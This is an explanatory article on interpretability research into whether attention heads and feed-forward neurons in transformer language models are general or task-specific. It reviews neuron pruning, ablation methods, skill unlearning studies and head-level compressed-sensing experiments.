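# General and task-specific roles of attention and feed-forward layers in language models

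## The two kinds of layer, and what counts as general or specialised

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. Researchers have asked whether the two kinds of layer also differ in how widely the model uses them, with some components serving every task, from arithmetic to translation, and others only one.

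Two claims about which parts of a language model are general have gained some acceptance. The depth claim is that attention heads in early layers serve every task, while heads in later layers serve particular ones. The layer-type claim is that attention as a whole is more general than the feed-forward layers. A 2023 experiment that deleted neurons to remove a model's coding ability combined the two claims. Testing either claim requires a clear understanding of what the components compute and a definition of "general", since at least three are in use.

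### From tokens to the residual stream

Most language models are decoders, so each position can use only itself and the text before it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table. Domyn Edge, a small model from October 2026, has a vocabulary of 115,272 tokens and gives each one a vector of 2,560 numbers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

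From then on the layers add to that vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the running total the residual stream. In each layer the attention part reads the streams of the current and earlier tokens and adds an update to the current one. The feed-forward part reads the result and adds an update of its own. Domyn Edge has 36 such layers. After the last of them, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. (Models also rescale the vector at each layer to keep training stable. Textbook formulas usually leave this out.)

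Because every update is an addition, the final scores are, apart from rescaling, the sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward layer and the original token. A natural way to study a component is therefore to remove it and see what changes. But this removes more than the component's own contribution to the scores, because later layers take the sum as input and will compute something different when a term is missing.

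### The attention layer

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, using three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to that point, and mixes the values accordingly:

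$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O z_i$$

The query encodes what sort of token is relevant at position $i$, and the key encodes what sort of token is at position $j$. The value carries the content that the head will copy if the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that such growth would push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

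Suppose the scores for three tokens are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head's output is mostly a transformed copy of the first token's vector. In the prompt "The capital city of France is", a head that put most of its weight on "France" would bring information about France to the last position, where the model has to produce "Paris".

Each coordinate of $z_i$ is an attention neuron. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) calls it a "pre-out" neuron because it sits just before the output matrix $W_O$. Domyn Edge has 32 heads in every layer. Each head has 64 attention neurons in layers with a 1,024-token attention window, and 256 in layers that attend to all the preceding text. The heads share keys and values in groups of four. This arrangement is called grouped-query attention, and *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*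 (Raschka) describes it as the new standard. Heads in the same group are therefore not fully separate units, even when an experiment switches them off one at a time.

### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer reads only the current token's vector:

$$\text{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}} \, \sigma(W_{\text{in}} x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ widens the vector, from 2,560 numbers to 9,728 in Domyn Edge. Each of the 9,728 numbers measures how well the stream matches one learned pattern. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately to give the activation of one feed-forward neuron. $W_{\text{out}}$ narrows the result back to 2,560 numbers. In this way, each neuron adds its own learned vector to the stream, in proportion to its activation. Ferrando and colleagues compare this to a memory lookup, where the pattern is the key and the added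 vector is the stored value.

Four kinds of activation function matter for the evidence on specialisation:

- ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.
- GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, which gives a smooth curve close to ReLU's.
- SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, with a similar result.
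- Gated versions such as SwiGLU use two input matrices and multiply the SiLU of one product by the plain value of the other.

Meta's OPT models, which appear in much of the older work, use ReLU. SwiGLU has since replaced GELU in most new designs, including Domyn Edge. ReLU produces exact zeros, which makes it clear when a neuron is off. The smooth functions mostly produce small numbers instead, so researchers have to choose a cutoff below which a neuron counts as off.

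Both kinds of layer can have biases, which are learned constants that do not depend on the text. In the feed-forward formula, $b_{\text{in}}$ is inside the activation function, so it shifts the threshold at which a neuron switches on, while $b_{\text{out}}$ adds the same vector to the stream every time. An attention layer can have biases on its queries, keys, values and output, but none of these acts as a threshold on an attention neuron. For example, a value bias shifts $z_i$ by the same amount on every input, because the attention weights add up to one.

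Models vary considerably in whether their layers have biases. According to Pochinkov and Schoots, OPT, Pythia and RoBERTa have biases in both kinds of layer, and Galactica has them in neither. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo leave them out. Some models still use attention biases, however. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) lists them in GLM-4.5 and in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The latter also adds a learned constant to the softmax, so that a head with little to attend to can put its weight there instead of on an arbitrary token.

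### What separates the two, and where the separation blurs

In the textbook design, only attention moves information between tokens, and only feed-forward layers apply an elementwise activation function. Attention is nonlinear as a whole because its weights depend on the text through a softmax. Once those weights are fixed, the path from the residual stream through $W_V$ and $W_O$ and back is linear.

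This makes it hard to compare attention neurons with feed-forward neurons. If we rotate the coordinates of a head's values by some matrix and undo the rotation in $W_O$, the head's output stays exactly the same, but every neuron in the head has a different activation. Nothing in the computation singles out the original coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues point out more generally that an elementwise function removes this freedom to rotate, so individual feed-forward neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. If feed-forward neurons look more specialised than attention neurons, part of the difference could therefore come from the choice of coordinates. For example, a head may contain a direction devoted to code that is spread over all 64 of its neurons.

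The difference between the two kinds of layer is less clear in newer models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each attention neuron by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered average test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761. They attribute part of the gain to the non-linearity that the gate adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$, where standard attention has none. The gate also removes the freedom to rotate $W_V$ and $W_O$ together without changing the layer's output. Some form of gated attention was common by late 2026, and Raschka's gallery shows it in recent models from Tencent, Meta and Moonshot.

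Many large models also replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few small feed-forward networks for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 16 out of 896, plus two that are always on. A model from the Marin project applies short convolutions, which blend each token with its near neighbours, to the experts' output as well as inside attention, so attention is not the only part of that model that moves information between tokens. GLM-5.4 runs layers 27 to 54 twice, and it is not obvious whether layer 30 counts as early or late on its second pass.

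Most experiments on specialisation predate these designs or avoid them. Pochinkov and Schoots worked on OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, and other groups have used GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Those models fit the textbook description well. It is unclear how far these results carry over to a gated mixture of experts.

### Three measures of specialisation

The cheapest measure is the activity ratio, which requires no tampering with the model. A researcher runs the model on two datasets, records how active each neuron is on each, and divides. Pochinkov and Schoots score a neuron by

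$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Importance on the target dataset}}{\text{Importance on the comparison dataset} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four versions of importance: how often the activation is positive, its average absolute size, its root mean square and its standard deviation. The thinking is that most neurons sit near zero on most inputs, so departures from zero are what carry information. Counting positive activations makes sense for feed-forward neurons but not for attention neurons, where no function sets negative values to zero.

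A ratio near 1 suggests that a neuron is general, and a large ratio suggests that it is specific to the target. With only two datasets, a ratio near 1 is weak evidence of generality, because a neuron that is equally active on code and English prose might still be useless for arithmetic. Later layers may also make no use of a highly active neuron's output.

Ablation damage gets at use directly. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, define a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially degrades one task while barely affecting unrelated ones. For a model $M$, a head $h$ and a task $T$ they compute

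$$\Delta_h T = \text{Acc}_T(M) - \text{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

which is simply the accuracy lost when the head is gone. A head that scores high on one task and near zero on the rest is specific, and a head that scores high on many is general.

The effect of removing a head depends a good deal on how it is removed. Bair and colleagues use zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero. The rest of the model may never have received a zero output from that head in training, in which case the damage reflects later layers handling unfamiliar input badly as much as any lost function. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, which keeps whatever is constant and removes only what varies with the text. The two methods can give very different results for a component that writes roughly the same large vector every time, because only zero ablation removes that vector.

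The mean can be a value that the component never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, whose average is the centre. It also describes a third option, resampling, which substitutes the component's actual output on some other input. All three methods share a further weakness. Ferrando and colleagues point out that when one component is removed, others sometimes compensate, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the component contributed nothing in the intact model.

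Researchers measure circuit overlap between whole tasks. They find the circuit for each of two tasks, meaning the set of components that cause the right answer, and count the components that belong to both. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did this for two word puzzles in GPT-2 Medium. They kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of each circuit and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were common to both. They also say that they have no exact way to quantify overlap. One obvious difficulty is the cutoff, since a stricter or looser one would change the count.

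Two tasks may also use the same heads because they share an answer format rather than the same reasoning. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its two tasks, which both end in a yes-or-no answer. It cautions against assuming either reuse or no reuse in a new setting.

### How the measures can disagree

The three can differ widely. In an invented example, a model has two components of interest and two tasks, writing code and continuing English prose.

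| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity on code and on prose | 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Activity ratio | 20 | 1 |
| Accuracy points lost on code and on prose when removed | 0 and 0 | 15 and 1 |
| In the top 2% of components for code and for prose | no and no | yes and yes |

A is a code specialist by activity, but removing it does no harm, perhaps because another component does the same job, and it belongs to neither circuit. B is general by activity ratio, since it is just as active on prose as on code. It is a code specialist by ablation, since removing it hurts code fifteen times as much as prose. By circuit overlap it is general again, because it belongs to both circuits. A component with so small an effect on prose can easily be in the prose circuit if the model spreads its work on prose across so many components that a one-point loss is enough to put one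 in the top 2%.

Component A has a rough counterpart in a real model. In one of the two puzzles, some heads in GPT-2 Medium steer attention away from a repeated name. Merullo and colleagues found that the same heads were active in the other puzzle, which asks for the colour of an object, and that they attended to colour words. But replacing the heads' signals with those from a different prompt raised the model's preference for the right answer by around 1 to 3%, which suggests that the heads weren't helping and may have slightly hindered the model.

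### What the two claims do and do not assert

If the depth claim is right, early heads should have activity ratios near 1 across many pairs of tasks, and later heads should have ratios further from 1. Removing an early head should either have little effect on performance or reduce it by a similar amount on every task, while removing a later head should mainly reduce performance on a few tasks. Circuits for different tasks should share their early heads and differ more in later layers.

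The layer-type claim is harder to define precisely because its natural units, attention heads and feed-forward neurons, differ in size. A layer of Domyn Edge has 32 heads but 9,728 feed-forward neurons. A head could look general only because it combines 64 attention neurons that serve different tasks, just as a whole feed-forward layer looks more general than any one of its neurons. Comparing attention neurons with feed-forward neurons makes the units closer in size but raises the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Evidence for this claim is therefore strongest when it holds at more than one level of detail.

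Whether early layers are general is a separate question from whether they are important. Importance is how much damage removing a component does, and generality is how widely that damage spreads across tasks. Bair and colleagues found heads in the first two layers of several Llama and Qwen models whose removal hurts many tasks at once, often leaving the model repeating itself. They list three such heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which are both important and, by the ablation measure, general. But the first two layers of that model have 64 heads, and the results for these three don't show what the other 61 do. When removing an early head causes broad damage, this is also partly because every later layer receives that head's output.

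The claim that early layers handle simple features is about what a head computes, not which tasks need it. A head that matched opening and closing brackets would do something very simple but be useful mainly in code. Picking the right item from several options in the text and copying it is fairly elaborate, yet Merullo and colleagues found that both tasks they studied relied on heads that do this, in the last third of GPT-2 Medium's layers. Showing that early heads compute simple things therefore does not by itself show that they are general.

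## Deleting neurons to remove one skill

The 2023 experiment that combined the depth claim and the layer-type claim was an early stage of the work that Pochinkov and Schoots published the following year. Its author wanted to know how modular language models are. In a modular model, separate parts handle separate tasks, so it should be possible to delete the neurons for one task without disrupting the others. The author tried to remove a model's ability to predict code while keeping its ability to predict general text, and then tried the reverse.

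### How the two claims arose

The models were OPT and Galactica, two families from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The author recorded each neuron's activity on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and on code from GitHub, then deleted the neurons that were relatively more active on one of the two. The author measured accuracy on both datasets as the deletions went on and summarised the result as a percentage, from 0% if the two abilities declined together to 100% if one disappeared before the other declined at all. Larger models scored about 65 to 75%, and smaller ones about 45 to 65%.

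The claim about layer types comes from a comparison in OPT-1.3B. Deleting feed-forward neurons separated the two abilities best, deleting attention neurons worst, and deleting a mix of both fell in between.

The claim that early attention layers are more general has weaker support, because the author never deleted one layer at a time, and nobody had yet checked what the model loses without those early layers. The evidence is plots of the neurons' activity ratios in each layer of OPT-1.3B and Galactica-1.3B, using one pair of datasets, code and general text. The attention ratios differed a good deal between layers and looked closer to even in the early ones, which suggests that those layers are more general. The author allowed that some of this could be random variation in a small number of heads. In Galactica, the feed-forward ratios changed little with depth after the first few layers.

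The author guessed at a mechanism in which early heads might, for example, join the last few tokens into a whole word, while later heads do something the task requires. The author also suspected that the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, are very general, but had not tested them, and warned that the overall hypothesis was particularly likely to be wrong.

### How selective pruning works

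Pochinkov and Schoots turned the procedure into a method they call selective pruning. It is meant for machine unlearning, which here means removing an unwanted ability from a model without retraining it. The forget set contains examples of the ability to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should keep. They also filtered most of the code out of the Pile, a step that was not part of the 2023 experiment.

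The first step is to measure each neuron's importance to the two datasets. If $z(d)$ is the neuron's activation on token $d$ of a dataset $D$ with $N$ tokens, and $\bar z$ is its average, the formulas for the four measures of importance are

$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z(d) > 0\}}{N}, \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} |z(d)|$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} z(d)^2}, \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} (z(d) - \bar z)^2}$$

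The root mean square gives more weight to rare, large values than the mean absolute activation does, and the standard deviation ignores any constant level. A neuron with an activation of 3 on every token would have an importance of 3 by the first two measures and zero by the standard deviation. The mean absolute activation, $I_{\text{abs}}$, worked most reliably across both kinds of layer, and most of the published results use it.

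A neuron's score is its mean activity on the forget set divided by its mean activity on the retain set. Suppose we want to remove a model's coding ability. If we ignore the small constant in the denominator, a neuron with a mean activity of 0.8 on code and 0.05 on general text scores 16, and a neuron with 0.5 on code and 0.4 on general text scores 1.25. Selective pruning deletes the first neuron early and the second much later. Although the second is quite active on code, deleting it would probably harm the model's performance on general text almost as much as its performance on code.

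Each round removes the highest-scoring 2% of neurons from either the feed-forward layers or the attention layers, but not both. Zero ablation deletes a feed-forward neuron by setting its input weights, output weights and input bias to zero. For an attention neuron, it sets the corresponding parts of $W_V$ and $W_O$ and the value bias to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots also tried adding each neuron's average contribution back through the output bias, but this did not work well in early tests on attention neurons.

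They then run both datasets through the damaged model, score the surviving neurons again and remove another 2%, for 50 rounds in all. Rescoring is meant to catch components that take over from the deleted ones. Deleting the same number of neurons in a single step worked slightly better for smaller deletions. With larger deletions the results were odd, and accuracy on code sometimes rose as more of the supposed code neurons were deleted.

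In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, this procedure cut accuracy by around 80% on code and 20% on general text. Removing fewer neurons cut it by 35% on code and 5% on general text. The model's code ability therefore relies on many feed-forward neurons that matter less for general text. Accuracy fell fairly continuously as more neurons were removed, so there is no clean boundary between these neurons and the general ones.

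### Feed-forward neurons against attention neurons

To compare the two kinds of layer, Pochinkov and Schoots measured the gap between the fall in accuracy on code and the fall on general text, and took its largest value over the 50 rounds. A larger gap means that pruning was more selective. The table lists these gaps and some differences between the models.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Difference | Dropout | Activation function | Biases |
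|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 31.2 | 0.1 | ReLU | Yes |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10.7 | 0.1 | GELU | No |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | −0.4 | None | GELU | Yes |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 | 0.1 | GELU | Yes |

Pruning feed-forward neurons is more effective than pruning attention neurons in three of the four models, by margins ranging from modest to very large. In Pythia, the differences are too small to favor either. The paper is slightly inconsistent about Pythia: its text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective, but its main table has attention ahead by 0.4. A second table, which skips the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the top ten, has feed-forward neurons ahead, 38.7 to 37.4.

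Deleting neurons at random also produces such a gap, partly because the two datasets differ in difficulty. Before any pruning, OPT-1.3B predicts the next token correctly about 70% of the time on code and 51% of the time on general text, so its accuracy on code can drop further. The attention figure of 28.4 for OPT therefore overstates how selective attention pruning is. Comparing the two kinds of layer is more reliable, because the datasets are the same for both.

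Whole attention heads were even less selective than attention neurons. After 20 rounds, deleting heads produced gaps on the second measure of 15.1 in OPT, 15.1 in Galactica and 18.9 in Pythia, compared with 37.6, 35.0 and 37.4 for attention neurons. The same table gives OPT and Galactica an identical feed-forward gap of 65.6. Two exact matches between different models seem unlikely, and one of the rows may contain a copying error. If the head figures are roughly right, they support the suspicion that heads look general partly because each one combines many attention neurons.

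The arbitrary coordinates of attention neurons could hide specialisation too. Pochinkov and Schoots partly tested this by rewriting each head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ with singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly the head passes each one on. The rewritten head computes the same thing as before but has different neurons. Pruning the new neurons was no more selective than pruning the old ones. This is some evidence that the original coordinates were not hiding specialisation, but the directions that a head amplifies strongly need not separate code from prose. A rotation chosen to separate them might do better, but Pochinkov and Schoots did not try one.

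In some cases, deleting attention neurons also largely removed one behavior with little effect on general performance. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments the model produced from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 18.0 to 18.5. According to the paper, the advantage of feed-forward neurons on code may depend on the task.

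### The dropout explanation

Only Pythia, of the four models, was trained without dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step. The other three used a dropout rate of 10%. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout in the feed-forward layers makes feed-forward neurons more task-specific, and that adding it to attention neurons might do the same for them. They cite a finding that dropout suppresses superposition, the tendency of networks to store several unrelated features in the same neurons.

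The direction of the results fits this explanation, since the three models with dropout favour feed-forward neurons and Pythia does not. But the explanation came after the fact. The paper's initial expectation was that dropout would make abilities harder to separate, because a network that keeps losing neurons at random benefits from spare copies.

Dropout explains the sizes of the gaps less well. OPT and Galactica have the same dropout rate, yet the advantage of feed-forward neurons is about three times as large in OPT. Something else must be contributing, and the table lists two candidates, the activation function and the biases. Dropout in the feed-forward layers also does not obviously explain the differences in attention. OPT's feed-forward gap is 13.4 higher than Pythia's, as dropout would predict, but its attention gap is 18.2 lower, so more than half of the contrast between the two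 models comes from attention neurons being less selective in OPT. In Galactica and RoBERTa, feed-forward neurons contribute more to the contrast than attention neurons do, though attention still accounts for a good part of it.

Pythia is the only model in the no-dropout group, so anything else peculiar to it, including its training data, would explain the pattern equally well. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without dropout, and prune both. If the dropout explanation is right, the layer-type claim would partly reflect how some models were trained, and Pythia would be the better guide to models trained without dropout.

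### Keeping only code, and telling Python from other code

In the 2023 experiment, pruning attention neurons worked much better for removing coding ability than for keeping only coding ability, at every model size. Pruning feed-forward neurons worked about equally well for both in the larger models, although it too reached something of a limit when the aim was to keep only coding ability. In that test, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than choosing at random, and the best method for removing coding ability was no longer the best.

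One interpretation is that attention mostly supplies general information. If nearly all attention neurons serve both tasks and a few serve only code, those few can be deleted, but no neurons serve only general text. The 2023 author leaned towards this view, but also suspected that the importance measures might not work in both directions. The activity plots give some support to that suspicion. In Galactica, most attention neurons were more active on code than on general text, so a score based on the ratio would have produced few clear candidates for removing general text. Code also contains English comments, which limits how much English can be removed while leaving code intact. But that would affect feed-forward neurons too, so it can't be the whole reason for the difference.

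Separating Python from other programming languages was much harder than separating code from general text. On the 2023 percentage scale, the small models scored between 0 and 20%, and the larger ones between 20 and 35%. This would be expected if most of the neurons used for Python are also used for other programming languages. Whether a neuron is "task-specific" therefore depends on the comparison, since one that looks specialized when code is compared with English prose may be quite general among programming languages.

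### What an activity score can miss

The score favours neurons that are near zero on most inputs and clearly active on a few. Feed-forward neurons often behave this way, particularly with ReLU, and such a neuron can easily reach a ratio of 16. Attention neurons have no activation function to hold them at zero, so the score can miss ones that are specific to a task. Suppose an attention neuron's activation is always +0.5 on code and always −0.5 on general text. The neuron distinguishes the two perfectly, but its mean absolute activation is 0.5 on both, so its score is 1 and selective pruning would treat it as completely general. Using the root mean square also gives a score of 1, and the standard deviation is zero on both datasets. Counting positive activations would identify this neuron, but Pochinkov and Schoots judged that measure unsuitable for attention neurons and did not use it there.

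Real neurons are unlikely to be so extreme. Still, part of the advantage of feed-forward neurons in the table could come from a score that finds feed-forward specialists more easily than attention specialists. Choosing neurons by the damage their removal causes would avoid this problem but require much more computation.

Backup components could also bias the comparison. If deleting a code-specific attention neuron causes another to take over its function, accuracy on code hardly changes. Pruning then has to continue into neurons that general text also needs before the damage to code appears, so attention would look general even though it contains code-specific neurons. Rescoring after each round reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because a backup neuron only becomes visible after the neuron it replaces has been deleted.

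### Comparing trained and untrained networks

An activity ratio may also reflect the text more than anything the model has learned. Code and prose contain different tokens, which activate different neurons even in a network with random weights. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, examined this by comparing Mistral 7B with an untrained, randomly initialised copy, and did the same for a vision model. For each of 19 kinds of text, such as code, biology and legal opinions, they selected the feed-forward neurons that were most active relative to their activity on the Pile, then counted how many each pair of categories shared.

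The patterns of overlap in the trained and untrained networks were clearly correlated. Training lowered the overlaps in Mistral overall, and the most extreme ones shrank roughly in proportion to how dissimilar the subjects were. Related categories, such as two collections of medical papers, kept or increased their overlap. Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that the network has some useful structure before training, which training then refines. A simpler explanation is that similar texts contain similar words, which activate the same randomly initialised neurons. Either way, a high activity ratio on its own is not evidence of learned specialisation, which weakens the 2023 plots because they had no untrained network for comparison. The follow-up used only one random copy of each model, so it is hard to say how much the pattern would vary between copies.

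Researchers deleted neurons for each category of text until a model's accuracy on that category fell by about 20%, then tested the model on the other categories. After the neurons for code were deleted, Mistral kept 78% of its original accuracy on code, 86% on the programming site StackExchange and 96% on physics. The method sometimes failed. Deleting neurons selected for their activity on philosophy papers left 78% of the accuracy on those papers but only 44% on the proceedings of the European Parliament.

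The team grouped the feed-forward neurons in each layer into 128 clusters with similar input weights, and asked whether the neurons for a given category fell into just a few clusters. In the trained Mistral, they did so more in the early and late layers than in the middle. If this concentration is a sign of specialisation, then specialisation in feed-forward layers does not simply increase with depth. The study did not examine attention, which the paper lists as a limitation, so it cannot test the layer-type claim or the depth claim as originally stated.

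### Feed-forward neurons that every task needs

The comparison between feed-forward and attention neurons used older models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Pochinkov and Schoots found a new problem in Llama 2 7B, which has gated feed-forward layers. After two pruning steps that each removed 0.5% of feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons, the model sometimes collapsed, with perplexity above 100,000 and a score of zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. This never happened when they pruned only attention neurons, so they attribute the collapse to a few critical feed-forward neurons, perhaps ones with very large activations.

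*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes the same contrast in more detail. Masking a handful of neurons can cripple a model's language abilities, but when the study masked up to 1,000 of the most important attention neurons as a control, perplexity rose only mildly. Measured by ablation, a neuron whose loss disables the whole model is about as general as a component can be. The claim that feed-forward layers are task-specific can therefore at best describe the typical feed-forward neuron, with a few extremely general exceptions.

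Such exceptions may explain a failure of selective pruning in newer models. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, applied the method to the feed-forward layers of Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and two Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They could remove school mathematics while keeping Python programming, but trying to do the reverse produced nonsense, even when they deleted only one neuron in ten thousand.

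Li and colleagues attribute this to neurons that both skills use. In Gemma 2B, they found neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords but also to tokens related to numbers. Their explanation seems right but incomplete, because ordinary sharing would more naturally cause a gradual loss of mathematical ability than nonsense after so small a deletion. Deleting critical neurons that happen to be more active on code would explain the collapse better. The team also had more success with a gentler method, which shifts a neuron's input towards its usual range on the skill to be kept instead of setting the neuron to zero. Some of the damage may therefore come from zero ablation itself.

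### More tasks, and a test with languages

Later studies have covered far more tasks than code and general text, but most did not compare attention layers with feed-forward layers. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) tested twelve tasks in Llama 2 7B and Bloom 7B1, and found that switching off the neurons for one task generally hurt that task more than the others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested 46 tasks in six models and disabled the top 0.1% of feed-forward neurons for each task. This reduced accuracy by 25.9% on tasks of the same broad type and by 2.5% on others. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) targeted individual weights instead of neurons, and deleted mathematical ability while leaving general knowledge and reading comprehension largely unchanged.

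The results also depend on the model. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) tested seven tasks by suppressing the 0.5% of neurons most important to each. In two Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this seemed to isolate neurons for particular tasks. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the same procedure brought performance on nearly every task close to zero. The method may have selected neurons critical to the Qwen3 models as a whole, or the tasks may share more neurons in those models.

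Two other studies did compare attention with feed-forward layers. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) removed abilities by further training and compared the effects of changing different matrices. Changing the query and key matrices tended to disrupt general performance a lot without helping much with unlearning. This is the first real support for the 2023 guess that queries and keys are general. The best targets were the matrices that lead into the feed-forward neurons. But changing $W_{\text{out}}$, the second feed-forward matrix, was as unhelpful as changing queries and keys, so results differed within the feed-forward layer as well as between the two kinds of layer. The study's explanation is that only the input matrices can switch a feed-forward neuron off, and a neuron that is off can't easily relearn.

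In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the same contrast in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, using human languages instead of tasks. They counted each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. This included the query and key matrices, so they counted more kinds of attention neurons than selective pruning does. They called a neuron specific to a language if setting it to zero changed its layer's output by more than a threshold on every document in that language. They then switched off these neurons in the middle layers and asked the models general knowledge questions. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost.

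| Neurons switched off in the middle layers | English | Other languages, average |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, attention | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Vicuna, feed-forward | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, attention | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Mistral, feed-forward | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Attention neurons selected as language-specific mattered for every language, and most of all for English. Feed-forward neurons mattered slightly for other languages and hardly at all for English. This agrees with the layer-type claim, in newer models and with a different way of choosing neurons, though the feed-forward effects are small. Unlike selective pruning, the selection method never compared a neuron's importance in one language with its importance in another, so a neuron important to all languages would pass the test for each of them. The attention result may therefore mean only that the method picked important attention neurons, and that important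 attention neurons are general.

The same experiments also bear on the depth claim, but on that claim the results point the other way. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the language-specific neurons in both the attention and feed-forward parts of the first several layers, English scores on a reading comprehension test fell by 0.5 points in Vicuna and 0.9 in Mistral, while scores in the other languages fell by 7.9 and 7.4. When they did the same in the middle layers, Vicuna's scores fell about equally, by 15.9 points in English and 15.3 in the other languages. Mistral's fell by 3.9 and 8.7, a smaller gap than in the early layers.

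They propose that the models first convert other languages into something close to English and then solve the problem in that form, so only the early layers have to handle the differences between languages. If so, early layers will look less general when tasks differ in their raw tokens, as French and English do, than when tasks differ only in what the model has to do with those tokens. Code and general text differ in both ways. The experiment did not separate early attention from early feed-forward layers, so early attention heads could still be general in these two models.

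## Switching off single attention heads

The neuron-deletion experiments give only indirect evidence about depth, because most of them pooled neurons from every layer or disabled whole groups of layers. Bair and colleagues tested depth more directly by switching off individual attention heads in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and recording which tasks the models then did worse on. Their results support part of the depth claim. The few heads needed for many tasks are all in the first two layers, but so are some highly specialised heads, and the main heads for mathematics are in the middle of the model.

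### Estimating a head's effect from random knockouts

Testing heads one by one is slow. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them, so a single pass takes 1,024 evaluations. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then tests all the others again, takes about 5,120 to find five heads. Bair and colleagues instead use compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, the steps are:

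1. Switch off a random 2% of the heads, about 20, by setting their outputs to zero.
2. Record the model's accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.
3. Repeat this 100 times with different sets of heads, chosen so that each head is off in about two runs.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the accuracy of a run from the heads that were off.
5. Switch off the five heads with the most negative coefficients and test the model on the full datasets.

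Let $y_r$ be the accuracy in run $r$, and let $\Phi_{rj}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 otherwise. The regression, known as the Lasso, chooses the effects $x_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(y_r - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{rj}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

where $R$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on. The first term penalises a poor fit. The second penalises every effect that isn't zero, so the regression explains the results with as few heads as it can. Without that penalty, 100 measurements could not determine 1,024 unknowns.

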